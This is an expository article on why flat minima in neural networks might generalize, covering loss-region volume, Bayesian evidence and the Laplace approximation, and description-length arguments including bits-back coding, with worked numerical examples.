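# Bayesian, description-length and volume arguments that flat minima generalize

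## Loss, curvature and volume in weight space

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network fits its training data and keeps fitting them when the weights shift a little. At a sharp minimum, the same small shift spoils the fit. Since the 1990s, researchers have argued that networks at flat minima predict better on new data. Some of their arguments use Bayesian probability or the theory of data compression. Others are geometric and hold that a flat minimum takes up more volume in the space of possible weights, so a search is more likely to find it. All of these arguments use the same few mathematical ideas.

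### The puzzle

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the network assigns high probabilities to the correct labels on a set of examples. The network generalizes if it also does well on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training.

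Statisticians traditionally explained generalization by limits on what a model can express. A straight line cannot pass through a hundred scattered points, so if a line comes close to all of them, the pattern is probably real. Large networks have no such limit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with only 2N + d weights that can fit any labelling of N points in d dimensions. The paper also reports training a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images, but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is chance. The same network also reached 100% in training when it was trained on the true labels without any of the usual methods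 for preventing overfitting, and it then scored 85.75% on the test set. The number of weights and a perfect training score are therefore not enough to predict whether a network will generalize.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) studied how memorizing networks behave on images they have not seen. They trained twenty networks from different random starting weights on the same set of random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each grew more confident. Twenty networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images as well as on the training images.

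Some weights fit the training data but generalize terribly, and they exist for real labels as well as meaningless ones. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained one network in the ordinary way to read photographed house numbers, and another of the same design with an added term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate batch of images. Both networks classified the real training set perfectly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test set and the other, a *poisoned network*, scored 28.2%. The arguments about flat minima are attempts to explain why ordinary training does not end at such bad solutions.

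### Training loss and its curvature

Write θ for the full list of a network's n weights. Such a list is a point in a space of n dimensions, so two networks of the same design are two points in one space, and training traces a path through it. The *training loss* gives every point a height. For a classifier it is usually

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where N is the number of training examples and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label yᵢ of example xᵢ. The loss is zero only if the network is certain of every correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3.

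*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is the standard way to lower the loss. It draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a short step the opposite way, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The starting weights are also random.

At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, and the shape of the loss nearby depends on its second derivatives. For a small displacement δ,

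L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here H is the *Hessian*, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. It has n perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that gives the curvature in that direction. A step of length t along the i-th eigenvector raises the loss by ½λᵢt², so a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.005 if λᵢ is 1 and by 0.5 if λᵢ is 100. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative.

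The loss has as many curvatures at a minimum as the network has weights, so describing flatness with a single number requires summarizing them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) compares several measures of flatness, including the sum of the eigenvalues of H (its trace), the largest eigenvalue, and how far the loss can rise within a fixed distance of the minimum. The oldest measure is based on size. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ...". The volume arguments start from this definition, and if the loss is quadratic, the volume has an exact formula.

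### The volume of a low-loss region

Choose a small threshold ε and consider the *low-loss region* around a minimum, the set of displacements that raise the loss by no more than ε. In the quadratic approximation this is the set where ½ δᵀHδ ≤ ε. Turn the axes so that they line up with the eigenvectors, and let tᵢ be the distance moved along the i-th. The condition becomes

½ (λ₁t₁² + λ₂t₂² + … + λₙtₙ²) ≤ ε.

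Moving along the i-th axis alone, one reaches the edge at tᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ). The region is an ellipsoid with these distances as its semi-axes. If one now measures each tᵢ in units of its own semi-axis, the ellipsoid turns into a ball of radius 1, whose volume Vₙ is π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ is the extension of the factorial to fractions. Undoing the change of units multiplies the volume by every semi-axis in turn. Since the product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H,

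volume = Vₙ · √(2ε/λ₁) · … · √(2ε/λₙ) = Vₙ (2ε)^(n/2) / √det H.

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression by a change of variables. When two minima belong to the same network and share a threshold, the ratio of their volumes depends only on the determinants. The formula breaks down if any eigenvalue is zero, and many are in real networks. The theory of degenerate directions starts from this case.

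In an example with two weights, curvatures of 1 and 4, and a threshold of 0.02, the region is an ellipse with semi-axes √(0.04/1) = 0.2 and √(0.04/4) = 0.1. Its area is π × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.063. The formula gives the same area, because V₂ = π and √det H = 2.

Measures of flatness can also contradict each other, even with only two weights. For example, one minimum might have curvatures 1 and 100, and another 20 and 20. The first is sharper by both the trace (101 against 40) and the largest eigenvalue (100 against 20). But its determinant is smaller (100 against 400), so its low-loss region has twice the area. A very steep direction reduces the volume little if another direction is gentle enough to compensate. An experiment that reports the trace therefore does not measure volume, and the two may rank networks differently.

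Doubling both widths of the first ellipse, to 0.4 and 0.2, reduces the curvatures to a quarter of what they were and increases the area fourfold, to about 0.25. With three weights the volume would grow eightfold, and with n weights it would grow by a factor of 2ⁿ (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*). For a network the size of the one that memorized CIFAR-10 above, 2ⁿ has close to half a million digits. Even a region 1% wider in every direction would have more than 10^7,000 times the volume.

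Numbers like these overflow ordinary computer arithmetic, which gives out a little past 10^308, so researchers work with logarithms. The product then becomes a sum:

log volume = log Vₙ + (n/2) log 2ε − ½ (log λ₁ + … + log λₙ).

Each direction contributes a term to the total, and flatter directions contribute more. Halving an eigenvalue adds the same amount whether the eigenvalue is large or small.

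### Priors, posteriors and KL divergence

In real networks, the plain volume of a low-loss region is often infinite. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If you multiply all the weights of one layer in such a network by any positive number and divide those of the next layer by the same number, the network still computes exactly the same function. Dinh and colleagues used this fact to prove that the low-loss region around any minimum of a simple rectified network has infinite volume.

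One remedy is to measure a region's volume with a *prior*, a probability distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data. The usual choice is the distribution from which training draws its starting weights, often a bell curve centred on zero. Regions where the weights are very large then add almost no volume. The total volume of weight space is 1, and a region's volume is the probability that a random draw from the prior lands in it.

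If the loss is an average of negative log probabilities, the probability that weights θ give to all N training labels is exp(−N·L(θ)). In Bayesian inference, the *posterior*, or the distribution over weights given the data, is proportional to the prior times this probability, so it concentrates where the loss is low and the prior is not negligible. The average of exp(−N·L(θ)) over the prior is the *evidence*. It contains what Bayesians call an "Occam factor", which penalizes finely tuned weights.

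The *KL divergence* measures how far a distribution q is from another distribution p. It is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, measured in bits for base-2 logarithms and nats for natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. It is directly related to volume when p is the prior and q is the prior restricted to a region A and rescaled to have total probability 1. The divergence is then −log P(A), where P(A) is the prior probability of A. If A contains 1/1,024 of the prior probability, the divergence is 10 bits, and each halving of P(A) adds another bit.

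KL divergence can also compare the predictions of two networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use it to define a region around a trained network by behaviour instead of loss. The region contains all weights whose predictions stay within a small KL divergence of the trained network's, and they call its size the *local volume*. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, they estimate that a random draw from the distribution used to initialize the weights has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this region.

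### Three meanings of "basin"

So far, "volume" has meant the size of a low-loss region around one minimum. The literature calls this region a "basin", but it also uses that word for two other things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting weights from which training ends at a given minimum. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) borrow the term from dynamical systems. The size of a basin has no fixed relation to the size of the low-loss region around its minimum. If the loss surface is shaped like a wide funnel that drains into a narrow pipe, almost every starting point leads to the pipe, but the low-loss region is small. Wu and colleagues observe that networks with random starting weights almost always reach minima that generalize well, and infer that the basins of attraction of bad minima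 have negligible volume by comparison. The inference is sound, but it explains less than it seems to. If starting weights are drawn uniformly, a basin's volume is proportional to the chance that training ends at its minimum, so saying that training finds large basins only restates that it finds the minima it usually finds.

The same statement could be false for low-loss regions, so it is worth testing. Huang and colleagues argue in terms of attraction but measure the region where the loss stays below 0.1, a definition they adopt "simply because the volume of this set is efficiently computable". Their argument therefore still needs evidence that large low-loss regions attract training more often.

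The third usage concerns how all the weight settings that fit the training data are distributed by test accuracy. It requires neither a Hessian nor a particular minimum. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, write g(A, Q) for the volume of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. In their experiments each weight is either +1 or −1, so g is a count, and its values sum to 2ⁿ for n weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, treat the continuous case. They confine every weight to a bounded interval, keep the settings whose error on each training example is within a tolerance, and sample uniformly from them. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, sample from such a set by *guess and check*. They draw random weights, discard every network that makes a training error, and average the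 test error of the rest.

Volume in this sense can favour networks whose own low-loss regions are small, provided there are enough such regions. A million regions of volume 1 have a larger total volume than a single region of volume 1,000. Because volumes vary so widely in high dimensions, the number of small regions may have to be enormous, but this is possible, and Fan and colleagues also allow for it.

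The name *volume hypothesis* goes back to *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023). The hypothesis is best read as a claim about solutions collectively, that networks generalize because solutions that generalize well fill most of the weight space that fits the data. Pakman and colleagues define it this way, and note that Scherlis and Belrose, as well as Fan and colleagues, use the name for a different claim, about the volume of low-loss regions.

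### Good and found

Arguments about flatness often combine two claims. The first, *flatness is good*, is that among networks that fit the same training data, those at flatter minima tend to predict better on new data. The second, *flatness is found*, is that training tends to end at flat minima because they take up more of weight space.

Explaining generalization by flat minima requires both that training finds flat minima and that flat minima generalize better. Either claim could hold without the other, and Fan and colleagues found a case where only the first did. They trained networks on small fractions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared them with networks trained on more of it, measuring every volume by the loss on the small training set alone. Training on the small set led to larger regions, as the first claim predicts. The networks trained on more data were in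 smaller regions that training on the small set never reached, but they were much better at classifying new digits.

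## Why Bayesian evidence favours flat minima

Bayesian statistics offers a reason to expect better predictions from flat minima. The reason comes from a method for choosing between models based on a single quantity, the evidence. David MacKay applied this method to neural networks in 1992.

### Evidence and Occam's razor

Suppose that two models, M₁ and M₂, both fit the training data D perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing the data are

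p(M₁|D) / p(M₂|D) = [p(D|M₁) / p(D|M₂)] · [p(M₁) / p(M₂)].

If neither model was more plausible beforehand, the last ratio is 1, and the odds depend only on p(D|M₁) and p(D|M₂). These are the evidence for each model. Dropping the M, the evidence is

p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the prior density and p(D|θ) = exp(−N·L(θ)) is the *likelihood* of the weights θ. One can picture the evidence as the outcome of a lottery. Draw weights from the prior, let the network pick a label for each training image according to its own probabilities, and ask how often every label comes out as it is in the training set.

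The prior is part of the model. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) states that two models with the same weights but different priors over them are different models, so they can have different evidence.

Simple models tend to have more evidence, because the probabilities that a model gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1. If a model can produce only ten data sets, all equally likely, each has a probability of 1/10. If it can produce a thousand, each has a probability of 1/1,000. For data that both models can produce, the evidence for the first is a hundred times higher, although both fit perfectly. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of data from a straight line. A model with one weight, w₁x, can produce such data, and so can a polynomial with a hundred terms, but a polynomial with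 random coefficients is hardly ever a straight line. Bayesian inference therefore has a form of Occam's razor built in, without a separate penalty for complexity.

### The Laplace approximation

For a neural network, the integral runs over all n weights at once, and an exact calculation is out of reach. MacKay used an approximation that goes back to Laplace, which replaces the integrand with a bell curve around its peak. Write

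g(θ) = −log p(D|θ) − log p(θ),

so that the evidence is the integral of exp(−g(θ)). Let θ* be the point where g is lowest. This is the peak of the posterior, and it is also a minimum of the training loss with a penalty from the prior added. As with the loss at a minimum, for a small displacement δ,

g(θ* + δ) ≈ g(θ*) + ½ δᵀAδ,

where A is the Hessian of g, the negative log posterior. Putting this into the integral gives

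p(D) ≈ exp(−g(θ*)) · ∫ exp(−½ δᵀAδ) dδ.

Along the eigenvectors of A, the remaining integral splits into n separate ones. An eigenvalue a contributes ∫ exp(−½at²) dt = √(2π/a), and the product of all n is (2π)^(n/2) / √det A. Taking logarithms,

log p(D) ≈ log p(D|θ*) + log p(θ*) + (n/2) log 2π − ½ log det A.

The first term measures how well the best weights fit the data. The other three add up to the logarithm of the Occam factor. The last of these depends on flatness, because high curvature makes det A large, which lowers the evidence.

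### The Occam factor for one weight and for many

Take a model with one weight and a uniform prior over an interval of width 10, so the prior density is 1/10. Suppose the data are compatible with a flat solution, where the posterior has width 1, or a sharp one, where it has width 0.1. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width, so the evidence is roughly the best likelihood times 1/10 for the flat solution, and times 0.1/10, or 1/100, for the sharp one. For the evidence to be equal, the data must be ten times as probable under the sharp solution. With 100 training examples, this means an average loss lower by 0.023.

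MacKay interprets the Occam factor as the fraction of the model's possibilities that remain after seeing the data. For the sharp solution, the data rule out all but one of the hundred stretches of width 0.1 in the prior interval. Finding that solution therefore takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about the weight, while finding the flat one takes only 3.3. For the evidence as a whole, −log₂ p(D) is the length in bits of the shortest message that encodes the data using the model.

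With several independent weights, the Occam factors multiply. If each of 50 weights had the widths in this example, the Occam factor would be 10⁻⁵⁰ for the flat solution and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the sharp one, so the sharp solution would need a likelihood 10⁵⁰ times higher to have the same evidence.

The prior over a network's weights is usually Gaussian. If each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/α, then A = N·H + αI, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and I the identity matrix. The approximation becomes

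log p(D) ≈ −N·L(θ*) − ½α|θ*|² − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + Nλᵢ/α).

The sum has one penalty term for each direction. *Flatness After All?* (2025) derives a complexity measure with the same function, log(1 + x), from the Laplace approximation. A direction without curvature adds no penalty because the data have not narrowed the prior there, though the approximation becomes unreliable when many curvatures vanish. In a steep direction, the penalty is about ½ log(Nλᵢ/α). With 1,000 training examples and α = 1, it is 2.3 nats for a curvature of 0.1 and 4.6 nats for a curvature of 10. Over a thousand directions, the difference is about 2,300 nats, or 2.3 per training example, which equals the difference in loss between perfect predictions and a uniform guess among ten classes.

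Like the volume of a low-loss region, the Occam factor shrinks as the square root of a determinant grows. It needs no loss threshold because the amount of data sets the scale, and the posterior's width in each steep direction shrinks as 1/√N. The evidence also depends on the minimum's location through the term ½α|θ*|², so a flat minimum far from the origin can have less evidence than a sharper one closer to the origin.

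### From models to minima

MacKay used evidence to compare whole models. His companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), reports a good correlation between evidence and generalization for models that suit the problem, and recommends the Bayesian approach for detecting poor assumptions. According to Lotfi and colleagues, MacKay found only a weak correlation when all the weights shared one prior. Giving each layer its own prior width improved both the evidence and the generalization.

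The argument about flat minima requires comparing minima of the same network. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, make this comparison by dividing weight space into the basins of attraction of the different minima. The evidence integral then becomes a sum with one term per basin, and they call each term the evidence in favour of that basin's minimum. Most of each term comes from weights near the minimum, so the Laplace approximation applies to it. The probability that a random draw from the posterior lands in a given basin is proportional to that basin's term.

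Bayesian evidence bears on prediction because, if the true weights came from the prior, a region's share of the posterior is the probability that it contains them. Of two regions that fit the data equally well, the flatter one usually has the larger share, so it is more likely to contain the true weights. This conclusion depends on the prior, and it applies to whole regions. It does not guarantee that the network at the minimum of a flat region predicts well, since networks that agree on the training data can still disagree on new images. Smith and Le use the argument to explain why one random draw from the posterior often has a lower test error than the minimum.

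### Random labels in a linear model

Smith and Le applied Bayesian evidence to the puzzle raised by Zhang and colleagues, whose networks could memorize random labels yet generalized from real ones. They first showed that the puzzle does not depend on depth. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight for each of the 784 pixels and one bias, on 800 handwritten digits from MNIST, half zeros and half ones. With a weak penalty on large weights, the classifier memorized random labels perfectly, yet it generalized well to 10,000 new images when trained on the true labels with the same penalty.

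They then computed the evidence on the training set and compared it with that of a model that has no weights and gives both labels equal probability. This guessing model has an evidence of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, or a log evidence of about −555 nats. On the random labels, the classifier never beat it, however strong they made the penalty. On the true labels, it did for a range of penalties, and the penalty with the highest evidence also gave the lowest test loss. The evidence identified this penalty, and distinguished the random labels from the true ones, without using any test images.

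This experiment is weaker support for flat minima than it looks. Smith and Le varied the penalty strength, which is the α of the Gaussian prior, so they were comparing different models. The loss of a logistic regression is convex and has a single minimum, so, as they note, there are no sharp minima to avoid. The evidence also tracked the test loss much better than the accuracy. With the true labels and a weak penalty, the classifier labelled new images accurately but with too much confidence. Its evidence was far lower than that of guessing, which made it a very poor predictor of accuracy.

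Smith and Le could not compute the evidence for deep networks because the Hessian was too large. They relied instead on an earlier finding that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rises when a deep network trains on random labels. This fits their account, but the evidence depends on all the eigenvalues, and the largest can rise while their product, the determinant, falls.

### Evidence and batch size

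Smith and Le also proposed that SGD favours minima with high evidence. The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, while the noise from small batches pushes them out of sharp minima. Too little noise leaves them there, and too much keeps them from reaching a low enough loss, so an intermediate batch size should work best.

To find how it depends on the other settings, they treated SGD as a continuous process with random fluctuations. A step with learning rate η (the factor that multiplies the gradient) on a batch of B examples out of N has a noise scale of

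g = η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B.

If there is a best noise scale, the best batch size must grow in proportion to ηN. They tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. Trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the network did best on new digits at an intermediate batch size and could not learn at all with batches smaller than about ten. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. It also rose in proportion to N for training sets of about 20,000 images or more.

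These results are good evidence that the noise scale matters. They are weaker evidence for the role of the Occam factor, because any account in which moderate noise helps would imply the same proportions. Smith and Le did not measure the Bayesian evidence of the minima the networks reached. They also trained these networks without a penalty on large weights, so there was no Gaussian prior whose width could set the scale for an Occam factor. When they added a penalty, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably.

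The theoretical link is exact only for an idealized process whose noise has the right overall size and the same strength in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Such training would eventually sample from the posterior, reaching each basin with probability proportional to its local evidence. SGD does not meet these conditions, because its noise varies with direction and with the current weights.

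### Where evidence and generalization part

Lotfi and colleagues accept that evidence is the right tool for asking whether a prior could have produced the data. They deny that it answers the question of which trained model will predict best. The chain rule of probability shows the difference:

log p(D) = log p(D₁) + log p(D₂|D₁) + … + log p(D_N|D₁, …, D_{N−1}).

Each term scores the prediction of one example by a model that has learned from the earlier ones. The last terms resemble a test of generalization, but the first terms count just as much, and they score predictions by a model that has seen almost nothing. Fong and Holmes (2020) similarly prove, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, that the evidence is equivalent to leaving out p examples, predicting them from the rest, and averaging over every choice of held-out examples and every p, including values of p that leave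 almost nothing to learn from.

In a simple case, the model is a bell curve with known width and unknown mean, and the prior for the mean is another bell curve. Once the prior is fairly wide, making it ten times wider hardly changes the predictions, because the data determine the mean, but it reduces the evidence roughly tenfold. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore construct a badly fitting model, with a narrow prior in the wrong place, that has more evidence than a well-fitting model with a wide prior.

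In a second example, they generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies against a model with only three, giving every coefficient a prior with standard deviation 1. The larger model recovered the curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9 against 53.8 for the smaller one, giving odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of the worse model. The evidence favoured the model that predicted better only when there were fewer than 50 points or more than 296.

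A defender of MacKay can reply that the prior was badly chosen. The true coefficients shrink with the square of the frequency, so a standard deviation of 1 was far too wide for the higher frequencies. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that shrinks in the same way, it had high evidence and predicted well. MacKay would have called this a third model and welcomed the discovery. The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar point in a 2011 blog exchange with MacKay, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, writing that "bigger models need bigger prior distributions". Lotfi and colleagues answer that people compare models precisely when they do not know which prior is reasonable.

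It is also unsafe to keep trying priors until the evidence is high. MacKay discusses the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be, which has enormous evidence. He dismisses it because it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a tiny prior probability, and adds that people rarely propose such models seriously. Lotfi and colleagues built a model close to this. They took a Gaussian process, which has a prior directly over functions, and used a small neural network as the prior's mean, trained to maximize the evidence. The network memorized the training points, and the model made wrong and very confident predictions beyond them.

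Their most relevant results for deep learning come from 25 convolutional image classifiers of different depths and widths. They estimated the evidence of each network with a Laplace approximation. With a narrow prior (α = 100), networks with higher evidence were more accurate on new images. As they widened the prior to α = 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation turned negative, while the accuracies barely changed. Tuning a separate α for each layer made the correlation positive again, as MacKay had found, but tuning a single α for the whole network left it negative among the networks without skip connections, and the theory does not specify how many such settings to tune.

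### The conditional version

Lotfi and colleagues propose to drop the early terms and keep

log p(D_m, …, D_N | D₁, …, D_{m−1}).

This *conditional marginal likelihood* is the evidence for the later examples, with the posterior from the earlier ones as the prior. In the example with sines and cosines and m = 85, it was 28.9 for the larger model and 11.45 for the smaller, which is the correct ranking. For the image classifiers, they fitted each network to 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximate posterior, and scored the predictions on the remaining 15%. The scores correlated positively with accuracy under both wide and narrow priors. The largest networks were exceptions because their confidence poorly matched their accuracy, and correcting their confidence brought them closer to the trend.

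The change has a consequence for flat minima that follows from the Laplace approximation. Suppose the minimum and its curvatures stay about the same as the last examples arrive. The cost of a direction is then the difference between its cost with N examples and its cost with m, or

½ log[(Nλᵢ + α) / (mλᵢ + α)].

In a steep direction this penalty is about ½ log(N/m), whatever the curvature. With 1,000 examples, m = 800 and α = 1, the penalty is 0.110 nats for a curvature of 0.1 and 0.112 for a curvature of 10, compared with 2.3 and 4.6 under the full evidence. The penalty is still close to zero in directions with almost no curvature. If the conditional version is the better guide to generalization, then the number of directions the data determine matters much more than how sharply they determine them. MacKay's "effective number of parameters" is a related count.

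The conditional version can fail too. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, distinguishes two reasons why a model predicts badly. Its prior may conflict with the data, which hurts its predictions early on, or it may be unable to represent the true process, which hurts them permanently. If the model with the better prior is also further from the truth, it predicts better at first but worse later. Any score that averages over part of the learning curve can then favour the wrong model, as Kirsch shows in a simple regression task. The problem disappears with enough data, but Kirsch warns that even a large dataset can be too small.

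### Evidence in practice

Almost all of the smaller examples in Lotfi and colleagues use exact evidence, so approximation error cannot explain the mismatch there. For neural networks, the approximations add further errors. A Laplace approximation covers only one peak, and networks have many. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with data whose mean is sin(w), where w has a uniform prior between −a and a. When a is large, doubling it halves the prior density at each peak but doubles the number of peaks, so the true evidence stays about the same. The Laplace estimate halves because it includes only one peak. MacKay had already noted that relabelling a model's parameters can produce equivalent peaks, and that one should multiply the estimate by their number.

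The Hessian is another difficulty. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the exact matrix is often too expensive to compute and may have negative eigenvalues, and replaces it with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues. Many researchers avoid the Hessian and maximize a lower bound on the log evidence instead. They choose a simple distribution q over the weights, and the bound is the average log likelihood under q minus the KL divergence of q from the prior. It equals the log evidence only if q is the true posterior.

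Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, prove for linear regression that the choice of q can bias the result in either direction. If q treats the weights as independent, a common choice for deep networks, the bound leads to settings that attribute too much of the data to noise, and the model underfits. If q allows variation in only a few directions, the bound leads to settings that attribute too little to noise, and the model overfits, which Occam's razor is supposed to prevent.

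### Comparing minima of one network

Most of these objections concern comparisons between different models and are weaker for two minima of the same network. In the example with one weight, widening the uniform prior from 10 to 100 divides both Occam factors by ten, so the flat solution keeps its tenfold advantage. Similarly, for steep directions under a Gaussian prior, α cancels from the ratio. The two minima also have the same number of weights, so a penalty on that number cannot favour either.

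Some dependence on the prior remains, through each minimum's distance from the origin and through the directions that the data barely constrain, which may be most directions in a large network. Fortuin (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, argues that simplicity is always relative to a prior or some other system of representation. A flat minimum's large share of the posterior is therefore a reason to trust that region only as far as one trusts the prior.

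In the MNIST experiment by Fan and colleagues, the better classifiers had smaller low-loss regions on the small training set, so favouring larger regions can fail even within a single design. A Bayesian could accept this result and keep the theory, since a few examples may well leave most of the posterior on worse classifiers, and more examples would shift it. But favouring the larger regions was then reasonable only if the prior was sound, and nobody chose the usual Gaussian prior over weights because they believed the right network had been drawn from it.

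## Why flat minima take fewer bits to describe

The description-length argument leads to much the same formulas as the Bayesian one, but it does not require assuming that the weights came from the prior. The prior is only part of a code that two people agree on in advance, and a network is good if it helps them send the data in few bits.

### The two-part code

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. If they have agreed on a probability distribution, she can send an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Without a network, they could give ten possible labels equal probability, and each label would take 3.32 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives the length of this message as 199,000 bits for the 60,000 training labels of MNIST and 166,000 bits for the 50,000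 of CIFAR-10.

A network that predicts the labels makes them cheaper to send, but Bob needs the network in order to decode them. In a *two-part code*, Alice first sends the weights θ and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions:

total length = bits(θ) + Σᵢ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The second part is the training loss converted to bits, N·L(θ)/ln 2. The *minimum description length principle*, which dates to Jorma Rissanen's work in 1978, is to choose the model with the shortest total description.

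A counting argument shows why a short message is evidence of a real pattern in the labels. There are fewer than 2ᵏ messages shorter than k bits, so most sequences of labels have no short message. Blier and Ollivier prove that if the labels are random, the chance that any code saves more than δ + 1 bits over the plain message is at most 2^−δ. A saving of 1,000 bits is therefore practically never luck. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to memorize random labels almost certainly achieve no such saving, because describing their weights takes at least as many bits as the weights save on the labels.

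### What a tolerant weight saves

At the usual 32 bits each, a million weights take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the plain message for CIFAR-10. Alice can save bits by rounding the weights, and the flatter the minimum, the more coarsely she can round them.

Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If the network tolerates an interval of width 0.02, Alice has to tell Bob which of 100 intervals contains the weight, which takes log₂(2/0.02), or 6.6 bits, as in the one-weight example of the Occam factor. If the network tolerates a width of 0.2, there are only ten intervals, and she needs 3.3 bits. Over a million such weights, the flatter network takes 3.3 million fewer bits to describe.

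The curvature determines the best rounding interval. Suppose the weight axes line up with the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Rounding to intervals of width s produces errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, with a mean square of s²/12. With N training examples and curvature λᵢ, this adds an average of Nλᵢs²/24 nats to the description of the labels, while describing the weight takes log(2/s) nats. The sum is smallest at s = √(12/(Nλᵢ)). With 1,000 examples, the best interval is 0.02 for a curvature of 30 and 0.2 for a curvature of 0.3. A weight with a hundredth of the curvature therefore takes 3.3 fewer bits to describe.

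However, even 3.3 bits per weight is far too many, because a million weights would take twenty times as many bits as the plain message for CIFAR-10. To be worth sending, the weights must average less than about a sixth of a bit each, so most of them have to work at almost any value.

### Getting bits back

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp found a code that can describe a weight in a small fraction of a bit. They started from a cruder code that rounds all weights to the same fine grid and encodes them with a Gaussian prior. Its length depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares, so minimizing it amounts to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. They called this code "a terrible waste of bits" because it uses the same precision for every weight, even those that could be less precise.

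Their alternative replaces each weight with a bell curve Q, which is wide if the weight tolerates a lot of noise. Let P be the agreed prior. Alice picks an exact value w at random from Q, on a very fine grid of spacing t. Her choice uses up −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) random bits, which she can take from another compressed file that she wants Bob to have. She sends w using the prior's code, which takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, and then sends the labels.

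Bob now has the complete training data. He runs the same training program as Alice, gets the same Q, and works out from Q and w which random bits she used to choose w. Because Bob recovers these bits, Alice can subtract their number from the number of bits she used to send w. The grid spacing cancels, leaving a net length of log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)] bits. Averaged over Alice's random choices of w, this is the KL divergence of Q from P.

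If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is centred on 0, a weight takes 5.9 bits to describe when Q has a standard deviation of 0.01, 2.6 bits at 0.1, and 0.015 bits at 0.9. A million weights at 0.9 take 15,000 bits. Centring Q on 2 instead of 0 adds 2.9 bits per weight, whatever Q's width. This increase corresponds to the evidence's penalty for distance from the origin.

Hinton and van Camp trained the means and widths together, so each weight became noisier until describing the extra errors would have taken more bits than the added noise saved. They could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the coding trick to Wallace in 1990. They also note that shortening this message is the same as raising the lower bound on the log evidence that many researchers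 maximize.

### Searching for large boxes

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper of 1994, turned the saving from imprecise weights into a training method. They fix a tolerable training error, which marks the edge of a flat region, and keep the calculation manageable by measuring boxes inside the region. A box extends a distance Δᵢ to either side of the i-th weight, and all the weights can move within their limits at once without exceeding the tolerable error. Up to a constant, specifying the weights to this precision takes

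B = −Σᵢ log Δᵢ.

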